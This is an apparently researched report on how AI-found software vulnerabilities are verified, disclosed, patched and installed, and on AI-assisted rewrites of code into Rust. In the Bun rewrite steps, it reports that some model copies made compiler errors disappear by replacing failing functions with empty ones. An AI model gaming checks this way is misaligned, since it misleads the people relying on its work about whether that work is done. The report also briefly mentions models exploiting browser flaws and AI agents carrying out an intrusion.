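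AI changes both the amount of new code and its quality. In CSO's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier writes that AI-written programs are generally full of vulnerabilities. Models learned from huge amounts of insecure code, and many people who use AI to write programs don't understand security. Schneier adds that the models are improving, but gives no flaw rate. If AI triples the code a team produces, flaws per line have to fall by two-thirds to keep the number of new flaws the same.

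AI review can catch some of these flaws before release, so users never have to install patches for them. Curl's developers use AI tools to check proposed changes alongside human reviewers, and Stenberg says the code they accept would be worse without the tools.

Fixes also introduce flaws, as PHP's incomplete repair showed. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately use AI tools to look for anything the fixes missed and for similar mistakes elsewhere.

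Some of the new code will be hard for attackers to study. Schneier expects people to have AI write small programs for a single task or organization, which outsiders can't download and which may exist only briefly. But he also expects many of these programs to stay on networks for a long time, and some to end up in shared libraries where attackers can examine them. Unlike curl, such programs may have no maintainer to run a scan or act on the results.

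## Checking reports and writing fixes

Finding a software flaw improves security only after someone confirms it, fixes the code and releases the new version. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress in software security used to be limited by finding vulnerabilities, and was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the ones AI had found. Anthropic's own search of open-source code provides the most detailed public evidence for this claim.

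### From a finding to a released patch

When an AI system flags a suspected fault, someone has to reproduce it, judge how much harm it could do, and check that nobody has already reported or fixed it. The maintainer then gets a report, works out a fix, runs regression tests (which show whether a change has broken something that used to work), and releases a new version.

AI has sped up reproduction the most, because a report can now come with a working demonstration of the attack. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says an engineer can verify such a report right away. He called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but found Anthropic's as good as those from people and sometimes better (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

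AI has made duplicate reports a bigger problem because several teams now find the same flaws. Anthropic's program has also duplicated its own findings, and in November 2026 it lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were repeats.

Models can also draft the fix. Anthropic's product page *Claude Security* describes a scanning tool that writes a patch for each validated finding for a person to approve. A draft saves typing and some investigation, but the maintainer still has to decide which behavior to change, a decision that held up PHP's developers for months.

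When a fix is released depends on the project's schedule. Heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that curl's team confirmed a low-severity flaw in May 2026 and scheduled the fix for the end of June. AI doesn't shorten a wait like that unless the maintainers decide to release more often.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source code

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

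Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people receiving the reports already had too much to do. The first reason has weakened with time. The table covers all severities and compares the May figures with those for 2 November, which Anthropic (2026) has since published on its disclosure dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list message (Coopersmith, 2026), preserves a copy of the May text.

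| | 22 May | 2 November | Average weekly increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 | 89 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, even though the share with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. This happened because Anthropic sent more than six reports for every patch maintainers made. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true pace may be somewhat faster, since Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes.

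In May Anthropic also reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average can include only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws were still open, many of them reported only recently. It therefore did not yet include the slow repairs.

### Why two counts of the fixes disagree

Besides the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Anyone can later use the fingerprint to check that the published details match the original finding. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) audited the ledger for VulnCheck in early September. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then, but the ledger had only 2,736 entries. Of these, 2,096 were reported but not fixed, 202 were fixed, 245 were withdrawn, 191 were not yet reported and two were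 duplicates. The dashboard listed 421 fixes, more than twice as many as the ledger.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the gap, but its definitions suggest that much of it comes from timing. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a patch lands after the report. The ledger names the project only when the disclosure window closes, and the policy at the time generally allowed 45 days between a patch and the release of full details. Garrity could see that the 202 fixes came from 113 projects, so Anthropic had already revealed those fixes. Many of the other 219 were probably fixed flaws whose details were still secret.

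The ledger was also incomplete. In June, three weeks after its launch, it listed 27 fixes, while the dashboard counted 97. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger also lacked the one numbered vulnerability Anthropic had named when it announced Project Glasswing. By September, Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice. The dashboard is therefore the better guide to the number of fixes, although outsiders can check only the part that Anthropic has revealed.

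Garrity also noticed that the ledger had more withdrawn entries than fixed ones, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. This is weak evidence against the claim, because Anthropic withdraws an entry when the finding turns out to be wrong, but also when it matches a known issue or when an edit to the details creates a new fingerprint. The 245 withdrawn entries could therefore include few false alarms or many.

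### Too few reviewers, or too many weak findings?

The number of fixes may be low because people can't check and repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2% of them as real. The firms had not looked at the other 31,590, so weak findings can't explain why most of those never reached a maintainer. Anthropic has also held back flaws it knows are real because it lacks the capacity to report them. In June Garrity calculated that reporting all the candidates at the pace of the first two months would take about 2.4 years.

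The other explanation is that many findings aren't worth a maintainer's time. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published more, including over 100 advisories, but its confirmation rate still overstates how many findings are worth fixing. The rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as faults in code that attackers can't normally reach. The firms also review the most serious-looking findings first. Because a "candidate" is any distinct crash or suspected flaw the model reports, the unreviewed ones may well be less likely to be real or worth fixing.

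Curl's experience shows how both explanations can be right. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the security team spent several hours checking the five reports from the Mythos Preview scan in May. The team accepted one as a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behavior that curl's documentation already explained. Of the 45 reports in November, 41 (91%) pointed to real mistakes in the code, which is close to the rate that Anthropic's outside reviewers found. But only five of the 41 were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. An outside firm and a maintainer can therefore agree that a report is accurate and still disagree about whether it is a security problem.

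Severity ratings show a similar split. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects' own rules for rating severity, which the model doesn't see. The outside firms agreed with Claude more often, giving exactly the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But that sample comes from the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when it decides what to report. Findings that a firm downgraded are therefore less likely to appear there, which may be why the agreement looks much higher than in May.

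The shortage of reviewers explains most of the drop between discovery and reporting. The reason maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them is less clear. They had responded to 71% of the reports, but a response could be a promise to fix the flaw or a refusal, and the dashboard doesn't separate the two. Curl is also a poor guide to other projects because people have searched its code so thoroughly that serious flaws are rare.

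### What maintainers can absorb

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, according to *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The number of reports therefore depends partly on the agreed pace, and hiring more reviewers would not raise it much for a project that has asked for fewer.

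In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends the model's findings to maintainers who ask for them, without human review by Anthropic. Penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 to be real and new and 11 to be real but duplicates, and rejected one.

Those results suggest that a maintainer would waste little time on false alarms. But maintainers now have to check the reports themselves, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service will speed up reporting more for OpenSSL and curl than for a library that one volunteer maintains at weekends.

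Other programs try to add capacity. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a standard disclosure process (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund for organizations that help maintainers patch flaws and automate the work (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The fund pays in Claude credits, which can cover draft patches and tests but not the time maintainers need to review them, so a shared team like Akrites seems closer to what overloaded projects lack.

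### Companies that fix their own code

Companies using Anthropic's scanner fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, which is 30 times the rate at which maintainers fixed the flaws from the open-source scan. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not report the number of companies or the severity of the flaws. But the companies used a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so they seem to have fixed flaws faster because they own the code, rather than because they had better AI.

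In a still larger cleanup, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Birchler (2026) quotes in *AI thinks different*.

Even a company that owns the code can fall behind on fixes. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026), drawing on a recording of a Microsoft meeting in mid-May, reports that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could patch them. A manager described "a mad dash" to fix them. In SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in April, and more in the first half of May. The manager wanted them fixed by the end of the month, when Microsoft expected the rest of the world to have caught up.

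Microsoft dealt with this by fixing critical and important flaws first and leaving moderate ones for later. The documents that ProPublica saw didn't mention low-severity flaws. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic, warned that Microsoft may be underestimating the risk from combinations of minor flaws, which Palo Alto Networks had found in its own products. Microsoft replied that it has long taken such combinations into account.

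### How reliable AI-written patches are

A patch can fail by leaving the flaw in place or by breaking something else. Automatically rerunning the original attack and the project's regression tests catches the obvious failures. These checks don't show whether a different input can still trigger the same flaw, or whether the patch has changed behavior that no test covers.

In the test of Claude Code on the AI Cyber Challenge's flaws, human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that had passed these checks. If a project had relied on the checks alone, about 38% of the patches it accepted would have been bad. The test used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably do better, but even a 5% failure rate would leave about 700 bad patches among the more than 14,000 that Palo Alto Networks' NOVA drafted.

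A bad patch can also come from a mistaken report. One of the 45 reports to curl recommended replacing correct code with a version that Stenberg says would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer who knew the code caught the mistake, but a system that applied patches automatically might have missed it.

Google DeepMind designed its patching agent, CodeMender, to catch such mistakes. The agent uses debuggers and other analysis tools to trace a fault to its cause, and a separate model compares the old and new code for unintended changes. When Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025, it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects over six months, some in programs with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The 72 fixes show that maintainers will accept AI-written patches, but the agent's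 success rate is unknown without the number of patches that reviewers rejected. Human review seems to have limited the pace there too, to about three fixes a week.

### Strain on the 90-day deadline

A disclosure deadline is meant to give maintainers time to fix a flaw while putting some pressure on them to do it. By June 2026, ten of Anthropic's findings had passed its 90-day deadline without being published, and Garrity counted 168 more that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws, and it gave the maintainers 30 more days before it would publish them.

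At the same time, Anthropic shortened the deadlines for new reports. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old deadlines assumed fixes moved at human speed and nobody else was likely to find the same bug, and that neither is still true. The table compares the old and new deadlines, as does Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

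| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before bringing in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Whether the shorter deadline helps depends on how maintainers respond. If outsiders would rediscover half of all flaws within a year, a flaw that stays secret and unfixed for 90 days has a 16% chance of rediscovery, compared with 5% or 6% over 30 days. A maintainer who fixes a flaw on day 30 instead of day 90 because of the new deadline therefore lowers the risk by about ten percentage points. But if the maintainer needs until day 90 anyway, publication on day 30 reveals an unfixed flaw to every attacker, and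 the risk rises by at least 84 points. On these assumptions, the deadline has to speed up about eight fixes to make up for each flaw published before it is fixed. At the much lower rate of rediscovery that RAND measured before 2017, it would have had to speed up more than 150 fixes, so the longer deadline made sense then.

This calculation overstates the benefit of early publication by treating every outsider who finds a flaw as an attacker. But it also leaves out one benefit, which is that owners who know about a flaw can respond to it, for example by turning off the affected feature.

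Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for flaws in internet standards and in software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. The new limits don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. PHP's flaw took 71 days to fix, so a 30-day deadline with the extension would have run out 27 days before the fix.

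## Getting fixes installed

Once maintainers release a fix, owners have to install it on every affected machine. Until they do, they may be in more danger than before the release, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. If outsiders rediscover half of all flaws within a year, an undisclosed flaw has only about an 8% chance of being rediscovered in any six-week period. An owner who takes six weeks to install a released patch faces a much larger risk during that time.

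### From the announcement to the last machine

Before an organization can install a fix, it has to know that it uses the affected product. Scanning software can check each machine against a list of known flaws. This works well on office computers but less well on forgotten servers or on code hidden inside another company's product.

The organization then ranks the patch against everything else waiting. Software can do most of this too. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive to US federal agencies, CISA publishes three facts about every numbered flaw: whether attackers are known to use it, whether they could automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. The organization has to add whether the machine is reachable from the internet.

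Testing patches is harder to automate. Ideally, staff install the patch on a copy of the system and run automated tests, but many organizations have no such copy, and the tests cover only what someone thought to include. AI agents could write some of the missing tests.

Many servers then have to restart, so someone must agree to the downtime. An AI agent can't decide that a hospital can go without its records system for an hour. If a supplier runs the system, the contract may determine who installs patches and how soon. The law firm Wiley notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that CISA has told agencies to review their contracts for this reason.

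Installing the patch is the easiest step to automate. Afterwards, a scan can confirm that the machine runs the fixed version. Someone may still need to check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove an intruder.

### How long installation takes

The best data come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) and from Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records. Each record covers one flaw on one machine, and all the flaws are on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the details behind the first three rows of the table.

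| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from detection to fix, fixed machines only | 9 days | 9 days |
| Mean time from detection to fix, fixed machines only | 32 days | 23.6 days |
| Half-life: time from CISA's listing until half of all cases are fixed | about 12 days | about 17 days |
| Median time until a company has fixed a flaw on every machine | 32 days | 43 days |

The half-lives are estimates from Qualys's figures for days 7 and 28. In 2025, 68% of cases were still open after 7 days and 35% after 28 days, up from 60% and 27% a year earlier. Qualys's reporting years run from November to October, and its separate curve for calendar 2025 implies a half-life of only about 12 days. The comparison between years is therefore more reliable than either estimate.

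The median held steady and the mean improved, while the other two measures got worse. The median and mean leave out machines that nobody has fixed. If a company patches six of its ten machines within a week and never patches the other four, its average time to fix is a week at most. At the end of the 2025 reporting period, 8.9% of cases were still open, up from 3.6% for 2024, so the 2025 mean left out more of the slowest cases.

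Even among machines that were eventually patched, the mean time to patch can be far above the median. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java framework, the median was 49 days and the mean was 266, because some machines went unpatched for a very long time.

Verizon's 43 days is longer than the half-life because it runs until a company has patched its last machine. For example, Qualys found that the average organization affected by Follina, a Windows flaw from 2022, had about 400 vulnerable computers. About 170 were still unpatched after 23 days, 65 after three months and 15 after a year. Verizon found that companies had completely fixed only 26% of the exploited flaws present on their systems in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. They had patched some of the affected machines for another 58% and none for 16%.

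People often mix these measures up. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, for example, calls Verizon's median a mean. Adaptiva's *State of Patch Management Report 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 200 professionals, and most said their organizations deploy patches within six days. They may have been thinking of when a typical machine is patched rather than the last one. The measured times may also be too short, since they come from organizations that scan their systems, and those that don't are probably slower.

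### Browsers, phones and servers

A browser such as Chrome downloads its own updates and needs only a restart to install them. Few other programs depend on it, so a bad update usually does limited damage. Phones update in much the same way, although many Android phones can't get an update until the manufacturer adapts it.

Companies increasingly patch other simple programs automatically too. According to Qualys' *Enterprise Remediation Benchmark* (2026), about 40 million of the 150 million patches it deployed over 12 months were installed without human involvement. These were mostly for common, low-risk programs such as Chrome, Zoom and the compression tool 7-Zip. Even automatic updates leave attackers time to act if the fix is public before the update arrives, as it was for the Firefox flaws that GLM-5.3 learned to exploit.

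Organizations take much longer to patch servers they run themselves, because other systems depend on those servers and may break if their behavior changes. Qualys studied 52 exploited flaws, and those on office computers generally had a median time to fix of under 14 days. The median was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, which runs business applications, and 232 days for one in IOS XE, the software on many Cisco network devices. Qualys chose flaws with well-documented attacks rather than a random sample, but that choice doesn't easily explain so large a gap.

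Some office software is slow to update too. Qualys found that the slowest applications, including Java, .NET and Citrix Workspace, had a mean delay of five months and ten days. It attributes the delay to compatibility testing and strict uptime requirements. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) sorts exploited flaws by product type and finds that, for nearly every type, more than half of the affected machines remained unpatched on average. Development tools had the highest unpatched share, followed by software for running virtual machines.

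### More fixes to install

Microsoft's monthly releases fixed 570 flaws in July 2026 and 398 in August. Infosecurity Magazine put the November total at 1,235, another record. Microsoft combines most Windows fixes into a single monthly update, so a computer that updates automatically may need no more restarts than before. But testing gets harder, because a company can't install only the urgent fixes.

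The patching workload was already rising before AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers. According to Verizon, the median organization had 16 known exploited flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Qualys recorded 527 million cases of such flaws, 78% more than the year before. Organizations fixed 480 million of them, an increase of 68%, but the number still open at the end of the period grew from 11 million to 47 million.

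Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, concludes that the volume has outgrown any process that depends on people, and that more staff or better tools won't close the gap. Verizon suggests, more tentatively, that the data may show a natural limit to how quickly flaws get fixed. In every year studied, roughly 60% to 70% of cases were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw.

The same records give reasons to doubt a fixed limit. The number of cases grew by 145% in 2024, faster than in 2025, yet organizations installed patches more quickly than in 2023. Volume alone therefore can't explain the slowdown in 2025. Organizations may have reached their capacity that year, or more of the flaws may have been in hard-to-patch products. The short patching times for office computers also suggest that much of the delay comes from approvals and scheduling, which a company can change. Qualys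 sells automated patching, so it benefits if customers believe manual work has reached its limit.

Verizon's data end in October 2025, before Mythos Preview and the surge in fixes that followed. They show that installation slowed as volume rose in 2025, but not whether it slowed further in 2026.

### The three-day deadline

CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026. The directive is compulsory for US federal civilian agencies but doesn't cover national security systems. Agencies answer four questions about each flaw:

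1. Can the public internet reach the machine?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Could an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

Each of the four questions has two possible answers, which gives 16 combinations with different deadlines. If all four answers are the more dangerous ones, the agency has three days to fix the flaw, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in, according to Tenable. Agencies can leave lower-risk flaws for later.

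The shortest deadline applies only to machines exposed to the internet. These include servers and network devices, where fixes take among the longest to install in Qualys's data. An agency may therefore need advance agreements that let staff take these machines down at short notice.

Postponing other fixes makes sense if attackers concentrate on a small share of flaws. Of the 48,172 flaws published in 2025, Qualys counted only 357 that were remotely exploitable, had working public exploit code and were being used by attackers. Attackers also tend to lose interest in a flaw. Verizon found that the chance of renewed attacks roughly halves after 30 days without any, halves again by 90 days and again by about nine months. Verizon warns that AI could change this pattern, which depends on attackers having limited time to build and maintain exploits.

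Agencies got 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, makes its matching rules mandatory on the same day. Compliance figures from before then would mean little. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's earlier directive required agencies to report their progress on known exploited flaws but didn't penalize those that missed deadlines. For comparison, organizations in Qualys's data had fixed only about a third of cases a week after CISA listed the flaw.

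### When fast updates do harm

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. The update contained new rules for detecting attacks rather than a patch. CrowdStrike sent such rules to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to run an older version of its software as a precaution.

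An owner can compare this danger with the danger of waiting. Let *q* be the chance that an update is faulty and that other users discover this during the delay, and *B* the cost of the outage it would cause. Let *p* be the chance of a break-in during the delay, and *C* its cost. Waiting pays only if

q × B > p × C

Suppose one update in 1,000 causes an outage, and an outage costs a tenth as much as a break-in. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a break-in during the delay is below one in 10,000. A minor flaw on an isolated machine might meet that condition, but a PaperCut server open to the internet in late August 2026 would not have met it. For a control system whose failure could injure someone, the cost of an outage (*B*) may be much larger than the cost of a break-in (*C*), so waiting may be the better choice.

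Attackers can also hide malicious code in an update to software that customers trust. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, installed updates in which Russian spies had hidden a backdoor. Waiting a month would not have helped, because the updates had been available for about nine months before anyone discovered the spying. Waiting did help in 2024, when someone hid a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in Linux. A programmer noticed it after about five weeks, before most major versions of Linux had adopted the new release.

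A staged rollout keeps most of the benefit of speed. The vendor or owner sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for problems and then widens the group. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The crashes were immediate, so a pause of an hour or two would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases for its detection rules. Staging offers less protection against an update that attackers have tampered with, since they can delay their code. The malicious code in SolarWinds' update stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

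### Protection while a patch waits

Owners who can't patch quickly can make the flaw harder to reach. They can turn off the affected feature, block the machine from the internet, or set a firewall to reject requests that look like the attack. Qualys recommends such measures for servers and network equipment whose patches take weeks or months. Many of these measures need no restart, and staff can reverse them quickly if something breaks.

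Temporary measures have limits. A firewall rule may miss a new version of the attack. Isolating a machine may stop the service it provides, and it won't stop an attacker who is already on the same part of the network. The flaw remains until someone installs the patch, and people may use a temporary measure that seems to work as an excuse not to install it.

O'Brien, the Symantec analyst, advises companies to measure how quickly they mitigate a threat instead of how quickly they patch. But mitigation can also be slow when it depends on people to act. Coker describes a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure in which AI agents worked on their own after the initial break-in. By Symantec's analysis, the institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but its response began 19 hours later and took another nine hours to contain the intruder. Software that automatically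 cut off suspicious machines could have removed most of that delay, but it might also shut down a healthy server after a false alarm.

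## Rewriting and verifying software

Rewriting software in a memory-safe language, unlike patching it, removes a whole class of flaws at once, including undiscovered ones. Formal verification can go further by proving that software never violates a written specification. Both used to be too expensive for most software, but AI has made rewriting much cheaper and is starting to do the same for proofs.

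### What a memory-safe language prevents

In C and C++, programmers manage memory by hand. If they get a length wrong or use memory after releasing it, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) usually lets the mistake through. According to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026), about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows involve such errors. Wallach manages a DARPA program that aims to translate C code automatically.

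Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and for how long, and rejects code that could use memory after its release. Rust programs also check array bounds while running. According to Wallach, rewriting all C and C++ in safe Rust would eliminate buffer overflows, the use of released memory, and type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. It would not stop attacks like Spectre, which exploit the processor's timing.

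A program that catches an error may still have to stop. Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025 because some of its Rust code assumed that a value was present when it wasn't. A crash is much better than a break-in for a website, but it may not be for a computer that controls physical equipment.

Rewriting a program in another language does not remove its logic errors. A Rust program can still show one customer another customer's invoice, and it will still let in an attacker who has a stolen password. Rust also lets programmers mark blocks of code as unsafe, which lifts some of the compiler's restrictions. Programmers need these blocks to access hardware or call libraries written in C, but memory errors can occur in them.

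A rewrite would therefore help a browser or an operating system a great deal, but it would do little for WordPress plugins, which are already written in PHP, a language that manages memory automatically. These plugins account for a large share of the flaws attackers used in early 2026.

### Android's record

Google's Android developers mostly left old code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust and other safe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell from over 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share was not simply due to other flaws becoming more common.

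By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even if four more remained undiscovered, the density in Rust would be a thousandth of the density in C and C++. The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, because people have had longer to search the older code.

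About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe blocks have fewer flaws than C because most of Rust's checks still apply to them and reviewers scrutinize them more closely.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in an image-reading library. Google caught it before any public release. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible memory, which would have turned the overflow into a crash and prevented attackers from exploiting it anyway.

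Rust also saved Google's developers time. Changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than similar changes in C++, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A team that writes new code in Rust may therefore improve security without slowing development.

Android's approach works partly because old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws, as happened in OpenBSD. But AI is now finding decades-old flaws, so C and C++ code that seemed safe enough to leave alone may no longer be safe enough. That strengthens the case for rewriting old code too.

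### An AI-assisted rewrite, step by step

Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, gets over 22 million downloads a month. Until 2026 most of it was in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator describes moving 535,496 lines to Rust with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so the account isn't independent, though it is unusually open about mistakes. The work went through five steps:

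1. Translate. Sumner spent three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Claude then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of the model translated all 1,448. Two further copies reviewed each change with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.
2. Compile. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors. Some copies of the model got rid of errors by replacing the faulty function with an empty one, until Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.
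3. Test against the original. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. They made more than a million checks. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms.
4. Remove unsafe parts. About 4% of the Rust was still in unsafe blocks two months later. Sumner expects the share to fall, but not to zero, because Bun depends on large C and C++ libraries.
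5. Release. Before the stable version came out, the team put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review, ran a fuzzer around the clock and offered a preview to users.

The tests missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One came from a check that also updated some data. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the release version, so the program failed for users even though it worked for developers.

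The translation also carried over an old bug that wrote one place past the end of a list. The Zig version had run without bounds checks on Mac and Linux, but the Rust version stopped instead of writing outside the list, which made the bug much less dangerous.

### Lines per day, and the rest of the calendar

GitHub took a slower approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. The rewrite produced 800,000 lines of production Rust (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*). It took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 of AI use, plus roughly three weeks of Toub's own time (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

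The old Copilot code was in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe. GitHub wanted a faster program that other software could embed, so the case shows how quickly AI can rewrite a program, but not how much a rewrite improves security.

The table counts lines of new Rust in both projects. For Bun, it uses the total of about 780,000 that Sumner gave in July, so the rate up to the merge is a little too high.

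| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| AI cost | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Time until the new code was merged | 11 days | about 101 days, in stages |
| Lines per day until then | 71,000 | 7,900 |
| Time until the stable release | 109 days | GitHub released as it went |
| Lines per day until then | 7,200 | 7,900 |

Bun's rewrite looks nine times as fast as GitHub's when timed up to the merge, but slightly slower up to the release. Sumner merged the Rust code on 14 May 2026, and the first stable version to include it came out on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Writing the code and getting the tests to pass took a tenth of the total time to release.

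If *W* is the time to write the code by hand, *s* the speed-up from AI and *R* the time for everything else, then

total time = W / s + R

Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to write the Rust version by hand. AI wrote it in 11 days, about 33 times as fast. If the 98 days after the merge would have been the same either way, the whole project took 109 days instead of 463, which is only about four times as fast. A model that wrote the code instantly would have saved 11 more days.

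The rewrite doesn't explain all 98 days, because the release also included many new features. But the schedule did slip. Piirainen, a longtime user, complains in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about a series of promised dates that began with 7 July, and notes that Bun had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting. Users who could do their own testing didn't have to wait for the stable version. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, switched to the Rust version on 17 June, about five weeks after the merge.

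GitHub's engineers moved one component at a time to Rust, keeping the old and new parts working together through 128 sets of changes and 135 releases, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Moving gradually limits the harm from any one mistake, but it requires temporary code to connect the two languages, which Sumner wanted to avoid.

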